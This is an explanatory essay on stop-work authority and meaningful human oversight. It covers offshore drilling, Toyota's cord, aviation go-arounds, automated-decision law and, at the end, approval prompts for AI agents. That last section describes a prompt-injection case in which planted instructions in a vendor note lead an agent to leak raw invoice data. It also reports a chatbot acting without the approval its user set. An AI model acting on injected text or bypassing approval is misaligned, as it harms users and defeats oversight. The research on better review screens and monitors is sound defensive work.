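On 6 July 1988, an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a fire that killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent oil into the same pipeline to shore. According to an account on the blog moonmetrix, they were slow to shut down and kept sending oil into the line for about an hour. This kept the line under pressure, which could push oil back towards Piper Alpha's broken pipework and feed the fire.

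A high-pressure gas line connected to Tartan ruptured about 20 minutes after the explosion, and two more gas lines ruptured at about 50 and 80 minutes, according to the timeline in IChemE's Loss Prevention Bulletin. According to the moonmetrix account, the neighbours could not have emptied the gas lines fast enough to matter, but stopping the oil would probably have made a difference. They would have had to stop the oil within 20 minutes to have any chance of preventing the first rupture.

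Popular accounts often say that Claymore's manager was waiting for permission from the company's control centre. Asking for permission takes time, and the person who grants it may know less about the emergency than the person asking. But a manager who already has the authority may also wait if a shutdown is expensive and he expects to answer for it alone. The neighbouring platforms were not on fire, so shutting down meant halting work that looked safe to their managers.

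Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. A minister's summary of his findings in Hansard (1990), the official record of the UK Parliament, attributed the underlying causes to failures of communication and weaknesses in management control. Cullen later said, in remarks reported by Energy Voice, that the practices and values of a workforce "are often shaped by the tone set by management". His inquiry also led the government to move responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive from the energy department, which had also overseen production. Some people saw that dual role as a conflict of interest.

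### The US offshore rule

Companies that drill in US federal waters must have a written safety programme, and a federal rule sets out what it has to include about stop-work authority. CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* and FindLaw's page of the same title reproduce parts of the text as it stood in 2025. The rule has five clauses:

| Clause | What the company's procedures must provide |
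|---|---|
| (a) | Everyone has the responsibility and authority to stop work, or decline a task, when there is an imminent risk or danger, and can do so "without fear of reprisal" |
| (b) | The person in charge of the job makes sure it stops in a safe and orderly way, and anyone who receives the instruction to stop obeys at once |
| (c) | Work resumes when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that there is no imminent danger, and someone records that decision in writing as soon as practicable |
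| (d) | Every job safety analysis, a written review of a task's hazards, includes the stop-work procedures |
| (e) | New staff learn the procedures at orientation, and every safety meeting reviews them |

The worker doesn't need permission to stop a job, and clause (b) means colleagues must stop before they argue. Clause (a) defines imminent danger as anything in the workplace that "could reasonably be expected" to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. A worker who stops a job on reasonable grounds has therefore followed the rule even if the job turns out to be harmless.

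The threshold is still high, because a worker who thinks a valve sounds odd may not be sure that anyone is in imminent danger. US federal regulations (eCFR) list the reporting of unsafe working conditions as a separate part of the safety programme, so a worker can report a vague worry, but the report doesn't halt the job. There is also some doubt about whether the phrase "in the workplace" covers a case like Claymore's, where the work was feeding a fire on another platform.

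Under clause (c), any worker can stop a job, but only the person with ultimate work authority can restart it. This makes it harder for an impatient crew to talk the worker into withdrawing the objection, and it makes an identifiable person responsible for the decision to resume. The drawback is that this person may also be responsible for keeping production on schedule.

The rule requires a written record of the decision to resume. According to the training provider OSHAcademy, companies should also document stop-work training and reviews, and keep the records for two years in case the regulator asks for them. None of the five clauses requires a record of how often people stop work or what happens to them afterwards. An inspector could confirm that everyone had been trained without finding out whether anyone had stopped work or suffered for doing so.

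### What workers do when they see a hazard

The RAD Group, a training consultancy, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries in 2010 and reported the results in *A Study of Safety Intervention* (EHS Today, 2011). While 97 per cent said their company had a policy that allowed them to stop unsafe work, employees stepped in on only 39 per cent of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw.

Nearly a quarter of respondents (24.6 per cent) said they usually stayed silent because the other person would become defensive or angry. Another 19.8 per cent said speaking up would make no difference. Discouragement by supervisors was not among the main reasons.

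The respondents' experiences partly justify this pessimism. They reported that the other person became defensive in 27 per cent of interventions and angry in 16 per cent. In about 21 per cent, the person carried on. The survey's figures together imply that employees stopped about 31 per cent of the unsafe behaviour they saw. The survey also found that people later went back to the unsafe behaviour 52 per cent of the time. If that applies to those who had stopped, only about 15 per cent of the observed behaviour changed for good.

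People also misjudged each other's motives. 82 per cent of respondents thought others usually acted unsafely to avoid extra effort, but only 8 per cent gave this reason for their own unsafe acts. More than half said they usually hadn't realised they were acting unsafely. A worker who assumes laziness is likely to start with an accusation when telling the other person that the act is unsafe would have been enough.

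These are people's own estimates, and they can't include hazards that nobody noticed. The RAD Group also sells training, so it has an interest in concluding that employees need better intervention skills. But a more recent survey, reported in EHS Today's *Why are Workers Silent About Safety Risks?*, had similar results. The most common reason for staying silent was a belief that nothing would change (36 per cent), followed by fear of retaliation from management (20 per cent), uncertainty about whether the problem was serious (17 per cent) and peer pressure (12 per cent). Fear was more common among entry-level workers (31 per cent) than among managers (19 per cent).

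*Stopping Unsafe Work Last Line of Defense* (Maurer, 2015) describes stop-work programmes as meant to protect everyone from negative repercussions. This protection addresses the fear of retaliation but does little for workers who expect to be ignored. They need to see that managers act on what people tell them.

### Toyota's cord

Toyota's assembly lines let workers raise a doubt before they are sure. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which lights up a board and summons a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point, then stops unless the leader has dealt with the problem and cancelled the call.

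Because pulling the cord calls a team leader before it stops the line, a false alarm loses little production. Suppose workers pull the cord 100 times in a shift, each stop would last 2 minutes, and leaders solve 90 of the problems before the line has to stop. The plant then loses 20 minutes of production instead of the 200 it would lose if every pull stopped the line. The worker needs only enough evidence to justify a visit from the team leader, so a sensible worker will pull the cord much more readily than someone who has to halt the whole plant.

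The cord also divides an override between two people. The worker has to notice that something is wrong, and the leader helps diagnose it and decide what to do. If nobody comes, the line stops anyway, so a busy or reluctant leader can't keep it running by ignoring the signal, as a manager could by not answering the phone.

The arrangement requires paying for leaders with enough spare time to respond within seconds. It also assumes that the work can safely continue for a short while. If a crane is about to drop its load, the worker needs the immediate stop that the offshore rule provides. An organisation can let workers call for help when they are unsure and stop work immediately when someone is in danger.

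### When pilots should break off a landing

In a go-around, pilots break off the approach, add thrust and climb away, usually to try again. Airlines tell them when to do this by defining a stabilised approach. In the Flight Safety Foundation's version, from 2000, the main criteria are that:

- the aircraft is on the correct flight path and needs only small changes to stay there
- its speed is between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it
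- its flaps and landing gear are set for landing
- it is descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute
- engine power is appropriate for the approach
- the crew has finished all briefings and checklists

The aircraft has to meet these criteria by 1,000 feet above the airport when the crew is relying on instruments, or by 500 feet in good visibility. If it becomes unstable below that height, the crew must go around immediately.

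At 500 feet, an aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per minute is 30 seconds from the ground. The crew doesn't have time to estimate the chance of an accident, but it can see whether the aircraft is more than 20 knots too fast. Because the airline chose the criteria in advance, the crew has little left to decide. Knight Capital's technologists had no such rule when their trading system malfunctioned.

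Crews seldom follow the rule. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Foundation, estimated that 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews break off only about 3 per cent of those. At the higher estimate, 400 of every 10,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would continue about 388 of them to a landing.

They also estimated that crews could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents by going around, but this figure is doubtful. They multiplied the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65 per cent) by the share that a go-around could have prevented (83 per cent). Their summary says that the 83 per cent figure comes from a study of runway excursions, in which aircraft leave the runway. Excursions make up about a third of accidents, so on that basis going around could prevent about 27 per cent of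 all accidents.

### Why pilots land anyway

The Presage Group, a consultancy where Curtis works, surveyed 2,340 pilots for the project. It asked them to recall their latest unstable approach that ended in a landing or a go-around. If a pilot had experienced both in the past five years, the researchers chose at random which one to ask about. Comparing the pilots who had experienced both reduces the risk that the results only reflect differences between cautious and bold people.

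| Answer | Pilots recalling a go-around | Pilots recalling a landing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Expected the company to support a go-around (1 to 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Confident of flying a go-around well (1 to 6) | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Company pressure to land influenced the decision (1 to 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Pressure from peers influenced the decision (1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
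| Company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |
| Company reprimands pilots for unstable approaches | 50% | 45% |

Fear of a penalty doesn't explain much of why some pilots landed and others went around. Few pilots thought their company punished go-arounds, and those who landed expected almost as much support for a go-around as those who flew one. The two groups differed most in how dangerous they thought the approach was. Some of the approaches that ended in go-arounds may have been more dangerous, because the pilots who flew them reported more wind shear, poor visibility and contaminated runways. These pilots may also have judged the danger greater in hindsight because they had gone around.

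Colleagues also seem to influence whether pilots go around. Among pilots who recalled a go-around, 56 per cent remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13 per cent of those who landed. Pilots who landed reported more discomfort about challenging others.

Many pilots considered the rules unrealistic. When asked to set their own limits, they said an aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and rate of descent until about 500 feet. But those who had landed tended to agree afterwards that they should not have made that decision, averaging 4.15 out of 6, compared with 1.43 among those who had gone around.

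The project also surveyed 128 airline managers. Only 32 per cent said they knew how often crews across the industry complied with the go-around rule, and those who gave a figure put it at 20 per cent on average. They estimated their own companies' rates even higher, at 34 per cent. Only 164 of the 880 people who opened the survey finished it, so the managers who did may have been more interested in the subject than most.

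Some airlines also require a go-around when an approach breaks a single criterion, but set their monitoring software to report only approaches that break two or more. As Blajev and Curtis point out, pilots have little reason to worry about an approach if their managers haven't asked for it to be reported.

The report recommends making no-fault policies explicit and ensuring that pilots and managers understand them. It describes automatic warnings of an unstable approach as the measure that could be most effective on its own. Without such a system, the pilot who isn't flying should call out the aircraft's state at set heights on every approach and, if there is a problem, repeat the call until it is fixed or the crew goes around. Because the call is required, a junior pilot who reports "500, not stabilised" doesn't have to decide whether to criticise the captain. The report also recommends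 that airlines set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew.

It also proposes dropping criteria that flag very low-risk approaches, so that pilots take the remaining criteria seriously. That may be sensible, but it complicates any later claim of success, because narrowing the definition of "unstable" could raise an airline's compliance rate without any crew behaving differently.

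### The risks of going around

A go-around can itself be dangerous. The crew has to change the aircraft's power, pitch, flaps and landing gear quickly, close to the ground and sometimes near other traffic. Pilots get little practice, because a short-haul pilot flies only one or two a year and a long-haul pilot one every two or three years.

Blajev and Curtis report that one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit or running low on fuel. If crews file reports mainly when something goes wrong, the true rate is lower. In recorded data from more than 1,500 go-arounds, crews exceeded the speed limit for extended flaps in 2.4 per cent of go-arounds in single-aisle jets and 3.4 per cent in larger jets.

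The project also reviewed 64 go-arounds described in published investigations. A delay in deciding to go around preceded 39 per cent of the high-risk cases and 8 per cent of the moderate-risk ones. The investigations weren't a random sample, but the pattern suggests that hesitating may make a go-around more dangerous. A policy that removes a reason to hesitate could therefore help even pilots who would have gone around anyway.

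If every crew obeyed the present rule, go-arounds would become roughly 14 times as common. The recorded data contained about 3 per 1,000 flights. Since 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and crews now continue nearly all of them, full compliance would add about 39 more per 1,000. Pilots would get more practice, but controllers would have much more traffic to rearrange. This is a good reason to reduce unstable approaches as well as to encourage pilots to break them off.

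Avoiding unstable approaches isn't enough, because just over half of landing excursions followed an approach that was stable until the landing itself. Pilots can still go around until they deploy reverse thrust, so a policy that treats the decision as final at 500 feet gives up time in which they could still go around.

### Whether the policies change behaviour

Newer evidence suggests that the problem has persisted. In August 2026 the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* warned that such landings had increased. It didn't give the number, so it isn't clear whether crews had become less willing to go around or had flown more unstable approaches. *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), a commentary on the warning in the aviation magazine AIN, still puts the share of unstable approaches that crews break off at 3 to 5 per cent. It gives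 no date for those figures and describes the problem as decades old.

According to a Civil Aviation Authority notice, continuing an unstable approach makes an adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely. The most common events are hard landings, deep landings and tail strikes. The notice doesn't give the baseline for this figure. If the baseline is stable approaches, the figure doesn't show how the risk of continuing compares with the risk of going around, which is what a pilot needs to know.

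The notice calls on airlines to assure crews that they will support a go-around from an unstable approach and never penalise it. A captain may still continue, but should be able to name a specific hazard that makes going around riskier on that occasion, such as a fault in the aircraft. Schedule pressure and unease about the manoeuvre don't count. This shifts the burden of justification from going around to continuing, which should make it easier for pilots to stop when the evidence is unclear.

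Neither Blajev and Curtis nor the Civil Aviation Authority offers a before-and-after comparison showing that a no-fault policy made pilots go around more often. A couple of airlines told the project off the record that their crews complied almost 100 per cent of the time. If true, this shows that high compliance is possible, but not which of those airlines' practices produced it. Similarly, the stop-work surveys show that workers often stay silent even though stop-work policies are nearly universal, but not how much more often they would stay silent without them.

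An airline could learn more by introducing the no-fault policy in one fleet before another and keeping its definition of an "unstable" approach fixed throughout. It would need to count hazardous go-arounds as well as hard landings, since fewer hard landings might not make flying safer if hazardous go-arounds increased. If it introduced new alerts and training at the same time, it couldn't tell how much the no-fault promise had contributed.

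Until someone runs such a comparison, the case for no-fault policies rests mostly on logic. Removing a penalty for false alarms should help wherever the penalty was holding people back. The pilots' answers suggest that at many airlines it wasn't the main obstacle. Entry-level workers, who more often fear retaliation, may benefit more.

### Production targets and the first costly stop

A company can keep its promise not to punish workers who stop a job and still leave them worse off for stopping. Suppose a drilling crew gets a bonus for finishing on schedule. A worker smells gas and halts the job for six hours, but there turns out to be no leak. Nobody disciplines the worker, but the whole crew misses its bonus. The next person who smells gas has to consider 20 colleagues' pay as well as their own. A contractor may have more to lose, because a client can decline to renew the contract without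 giving a reason.

The company can avoid this by leaving stopped hours out of the crew's target. But a crew that is behind schedule might then be tempted to stop work to protect its bonus. Having someone outside the crew decide when work restarts limits how much time the crew can gain. The company can also review whether the grounds for a stop were reasonable.

Until someone makes an expensive stop, employees have only the written policy to go on. They learn much more from how the manager reacts to that stop. In EHS Today, the RAD Group's staff argue that workers infer what a company really expects from what supervisors tell people to do, what they reward and what they focus on. A manager who first asks how soon work can resume shows the crew that resuming work matters most, even if a letter of thanks arrives later. A better response is to ask what the worker saw, fix whatever made a harmless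 situation look dangerous, and tell everyone what changed. Telling everyone also counters the most common reason workers stay silent, which is the belief that speaking up achieves nothing.

Senior managers can make a site manager more likely to react calmly to needless stops by budgeting for them. If a company expects ten a year at $50,000 each, it can set aside $500,000 and keep the cost out of the site manager's results. The site manager then has less reason to resent a stop or look for someone to blame.

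## How the law tells real human involvement from a formality

When an automated system makes decisions about people, the legal rules that apply can depend on whether a human had a real say. In 1978 France barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is much broader.

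### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

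The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who does nothing useful. Article 22 applies if a bank's software rejects applicants by itself, but if an employee clicks "confirm" on each rejection, the bank can argue that the article doesn't apply and applicants have no right under it to ask for a human review.

In 2017 Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidelines to close this gap. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) quotes their demand that oversight be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the overseer have the "authority and competence to change the decision". A reviewer with that authority and competence can still approve proposals without reading them, like the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model.

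In a December 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to the bureau when its score largely determines the outcome, even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

### Uber's human reviewers

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after concluding that they had committed fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the drivers received a notice, had no personal contact with the company and lost significant income. They asked Uber how it had used their data. The GDPR requires companies to explain the logic of solely automated decisions, so it mattered whether Uber's decisions were solely automated.

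Uber said that humans had reviewed its algorithms' decisions. The court of first instance accepted this, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023, in one of three linked judgments on Uber and Ola Cabs. It found that on the facts the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner assisted the drivers. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. The law firm BDK Advokati concludes that a reviewer must be authorised and competent to change the decision, and must base it on the relevant data.

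A reviewer who never contacts the driver may miss some of the relevant data. For example, the software might flag a long detour as an attempt to inflate the fare when the driver was avoiding a closed road. The reviewer sees only the evidence behind the flag and will probably uphold it.

The judgments settled what Uber had to disclose but did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. In the case BDK Advokati describes, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused to give information to three of the four drivers.

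In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, traces the case to a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the authority said Uber had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and permanently deactivated some with low ratings, both without human involvement. Uber plans to appeal. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says the fraud suspensions were usually brief. But a human who reviews a suspension afterwards can only restore the account, and the driver still loses the fares missed in the meantime.

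### What the UK regulator expects of a reviewer

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put "meaningful" into the statute. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Failing this test has milder consequences than in the EU, because UK law now generally allows significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

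The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained the test in draft guidance in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), a human reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
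- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should do this for every decision, before the organisation applies it to the person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering its data doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved, so that a court would have more evidence than the organisation's description of its procedures.

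Reviewing every decision takes a lot of staff time, and the draft sets no minimum for that time. Suppose software proposes 1,000 benefit decisions a day and a proper review takes five minutes. The agency then needs about 83 hours of review a day, or more than ten people working eight hours each. Two reviewers would have less than a minute per decision, which leaves little time to use the training and authority the ICO asks for, even if they have both.

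One of the ICO's examples shows another weakness. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. The manager has real authority, because a different judgement would have changed the outcome. But if the clock was wrong, a manager who looks only at its records will issue the warning anyway.

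The consultation on the draft closed in May 2026, and the ICO said it would publish final guidance that summer. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* also describes a separate code of practice that courts will have to take into account, though it will probably not take effect until 2027. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently, so the regulator sees a need for clarity.

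### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its oversight rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, whether or not a human makes the final decision. A company therefore can't avoid these rules by adding a human reviewer. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a text that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

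- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The provision on automation bias may achieve little, because neither training nor instructions prevented the bias in the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

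While the EU was drafting the Act, the European Parliament proposed that people should not interfere with a system if doing so would increase the risk or harm performance. The final version of Article 14 does not include this limit. An overseer often can't know in advance whether an intervention will help, so the limit would have given hesitant overseers another reason to wait.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. A false match in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum could lead to someone's arrest, but EU or national law can waive the two-person check in these areas as disproportionate.

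The second person adds little if both see the same blurred image beside the same high score, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define "support", which could mean enough colleagues to share the work, or a manager who stands by an overseer's decision. Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) criticises the Act for lacking provisions on organisational oversight and on how long human oversight should last.

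These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Which of the six conditions the texts cover

| Condition | GDPR guidelines | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | ICO draft |
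|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Omitted | Implied by the power to stop the system | Named in part: review must come before the decision applies, but has no minimum length |
| Observability | Implied by "meaningful" oversight | Named: monitoring and interpretation | Named: relevant data and the system's logic |
| Retained skill | Competence named, practice omitted | Competence and training named, practice omitted | Training and qualifications named, practice omitted |
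| Headroom | Omitted | Implied by "support" | Implied by review of every decision |
| Organisational backing | Implied by "authority" | Named: authority and support | Named in part: discretion and authority |
| Freedom from penalties | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

The most serious gap is that none of these texts protects reviewers from penalties for overriding an algorithm. The US offshore rule, by contrast, lets workers stop a job "without fear of reprisal". An employee could have the competence, training and formal authority that the texts require and still face discipline for departing from an algorithm's estimate, as naviHealth's case managers reportedly did. A court might find that the employee's authority wasn't real, as the Amsterdam court looked beyond Uber's account of its reviews, but only after someone had brought a case.

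The EDPS addresses this gap in its 2025 paper on human oversight, though the paper is not a legal interpretation. The EDPS says that operators can exercise agency only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the system, and that they need enough time to review its decisions.

Two of its cases show how human review can become a formality. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to validate automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many processed them without proper review because performance targets put volume ahead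 of accuracy.

The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" oversight as having a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. This is a higher standard than having the authority and competence to change a decision. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Their involvement was real, because they changed the outcome, but it would fail the EDPS's test. That test is also harder to apply, because someone has to measure a reviewer's performance across many cases to tell whether the reviewer improves decisions overall.

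### Can a weak requirement do harm?

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. Suppose a city considers buying software that wrongly accuses many families of benefit fraud. Officials might reject it if it acted alone, but approve it because they expect a caseworker to catch the errors. If the caseworker can't, the requirement has helped persuade the city to adopt a bad system and given the public a false sense of security. Laux reports that Green surveyed oversight policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require.

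The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch its mistakes, but many doctors didn't have the time, tools or understanding to challenge it.

Dropping the requirement wouldn't necessarily keep bad systems out, because the city might run the software with no reviewer. Green instead proposes requiring a public body to justify the system in writing and to back its plan for human oversight with experiments on how well people and the algorithm work together. Officials could then no longer assume that the caseworker will catch the errors.

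Laux saw much to like in this proposal but pointed out that evidence needs a benchmark. Most people agree that fewer injuries are better, but officials would have to agree on what counts as fair before they could show that reviewers protect people from unfair decisions. Laux also thought that the Commission's draft of the AI Act could not be read as requiring such experiments.

He proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or badly motivated, as democracies do when they limit terms of office and let courts review officials' decisions. His six principles are justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

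Periodical mandates would mean rotating the outside auditors who check AI systems. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the developer, since objecting could mean losing it. Rotation weakens this pressure but gives auditors less time to build expertise. Collective decisions make it harder for one corrupt or biased person to determine the result. Laux suggests this could explain the AI Act's two-person check, though the Act gives no reason for requiring it only for biometric identification.

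Laux also distinguishes overseers who can change the initial decision from those who correct it later through reviews, audits or appeals. The second group could discover that a caseworker has approved every accusation for a year. But if the caseworker has less than a minute per file, replacing the caseworker or adding an auditor won't fix the problem. The city has to hire more caseworkers or send them fewer files.

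## Approving an AI agent's actions: what reviewers see and what they catch

An approval prompt is a request that a person allow or deny an AI agent's next action before it runs. The person supervising the agent may have to decide from a single line of text, such as a command the agent would run or the name of a file it would send. A caseworker with too many files can at least open one and read the evidence.

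### From proposed action to execution

An agent's language model can't delete a file or send an email by itself. It writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and other software carries it out. The approval prompt comes between the two:

1. The model proposes a tool call, which names a tool and the details it needs, such as a recipient and an attachment.
2. The surrounding software holds the call and compares it with a set of rules. In the order that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes, the software first blocks forbidden actions and then lets low-risk ones through.
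3. Any remaining action goes to the person, who sees a description of it and allows or denies it.
4. If the person allows the action, the software runs it and returns the result to the model. If the person denies it, the model has to propose something else or stop.

At the second step, users may not know which actions will reach them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". They concluded that a language model sometimes approved actions on the user's behalf without telling the user. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Companies change these products often, and an unsent draft does little harm. But a user who wrongly believes that every action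 will wait for approval is in the same position as Summer Yue after her agent lost her instruction.

At the third step, the prompt may show a command without showing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found this problem in 31 of 290 reports. One prompt showed the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine. Whoever approves it authorises every instruction in that script without seeing any of them.

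At the fourth step, the software has to run exactly what the person approved. If the recipient changes after the review, the approval covers an action nobody has read. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues therefore recommend another check whenever the details change (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026).

Even with an accurate approval prompt, the person has to judge two things, which *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes as the consequences of the operation and whether it fits the task the person delegated. Whether it fits often depends on what the agent did earlier.

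### An email that looks harmless

Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". While working, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

Approving the request would give the auditor the detail that the user wanted to withhold, even though the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer can recognise some violations from the request itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, but has to know how the agent made the file several steps earlier to recognise this one.

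Suppose the same prompt appears in another session, where report.csv contains only totals. A reviewer who relies on the prompt has no basis for refusing one request and allowing the other. The reviewer has a working "deny" button and as much time as they want, but no real authority over whether the invoice rows go out. They could open the file, but nothing in the prompt suggests that this file needs checking more than any other.

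### Four screens for the same decision

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen would help by recruiting 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigning 20 to each of four screen designs. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests came from an agent handling email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Half were harmless and half would have broken the user's rules.

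The fourth screen showed the user's restriction verbatim, the exact action and, above the buttons, a statement of the action's combined effect. In the invoice case, the reviewer could read there that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approving would transfer it to the auditor. The reviewer could also open the recorded events behind the statement. The screen didn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the effect with the restriction.

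| Screen | What it showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | The description and the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | The exact details, the user's restriction and every earlier event in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
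| Linked consequences | The same facts as the log, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Between the first screen and the last, approvals of harmful actions fell by more than half, while the median decision time roughly doubled. Participants also rated the work as more demanding.

In a rough estimate from the pooled decisions, sensitivity (d′) rises from about 1.3 with the conventional prompt to 1.8 with the linked screen, and the criterion (c) falls from about 0.75 to 0.19. This means people became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and needed less evidence to refuse.

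The lower criterion seems to account for more of the improvement. Harmful approvals would have fallen from 55 per cent to about 33 per cent if only the criterion had changed, and to about 45 per cent if only sensitivity had changed. These estimates ignore differences between individuals and rest partly on just 10 refusals of harmless requests with the first screen and 17 with the last.

Linking the facts did not clearly help people more than listing them. Participants approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the linked screen and 39 with the log. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the linked screen, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen.

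Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts, including the user's restriction, which the first two screens left out. A user who had typed "summary totals only" ten minutes earlier would probably remember it, so seeing it again may help them less than it helped the volunteers. A reviewer who approves actions on someone else's behalf would need to see the restriction.

The linked screen is useful only if its statements are correct, as they were in this experiment. In practice, software has to produce them by tracking which files the agent read and what it made from them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do this and tested it separately on 120 harmful requests. It flagged 107, missed seven and lacked enough evidence to judge the other six. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier events, it flagged 69 when it had complete records and 51 when it had partial ones.

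They also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. One agent then carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52 and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software decide the clear cases and sending people the cases that lack evidence, with a note of what is missing.

### Faster checking and the same misses

A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses the web, asks for approval before irreversible actions and leaves a step-by-step record, or trace, in text and screenshots.

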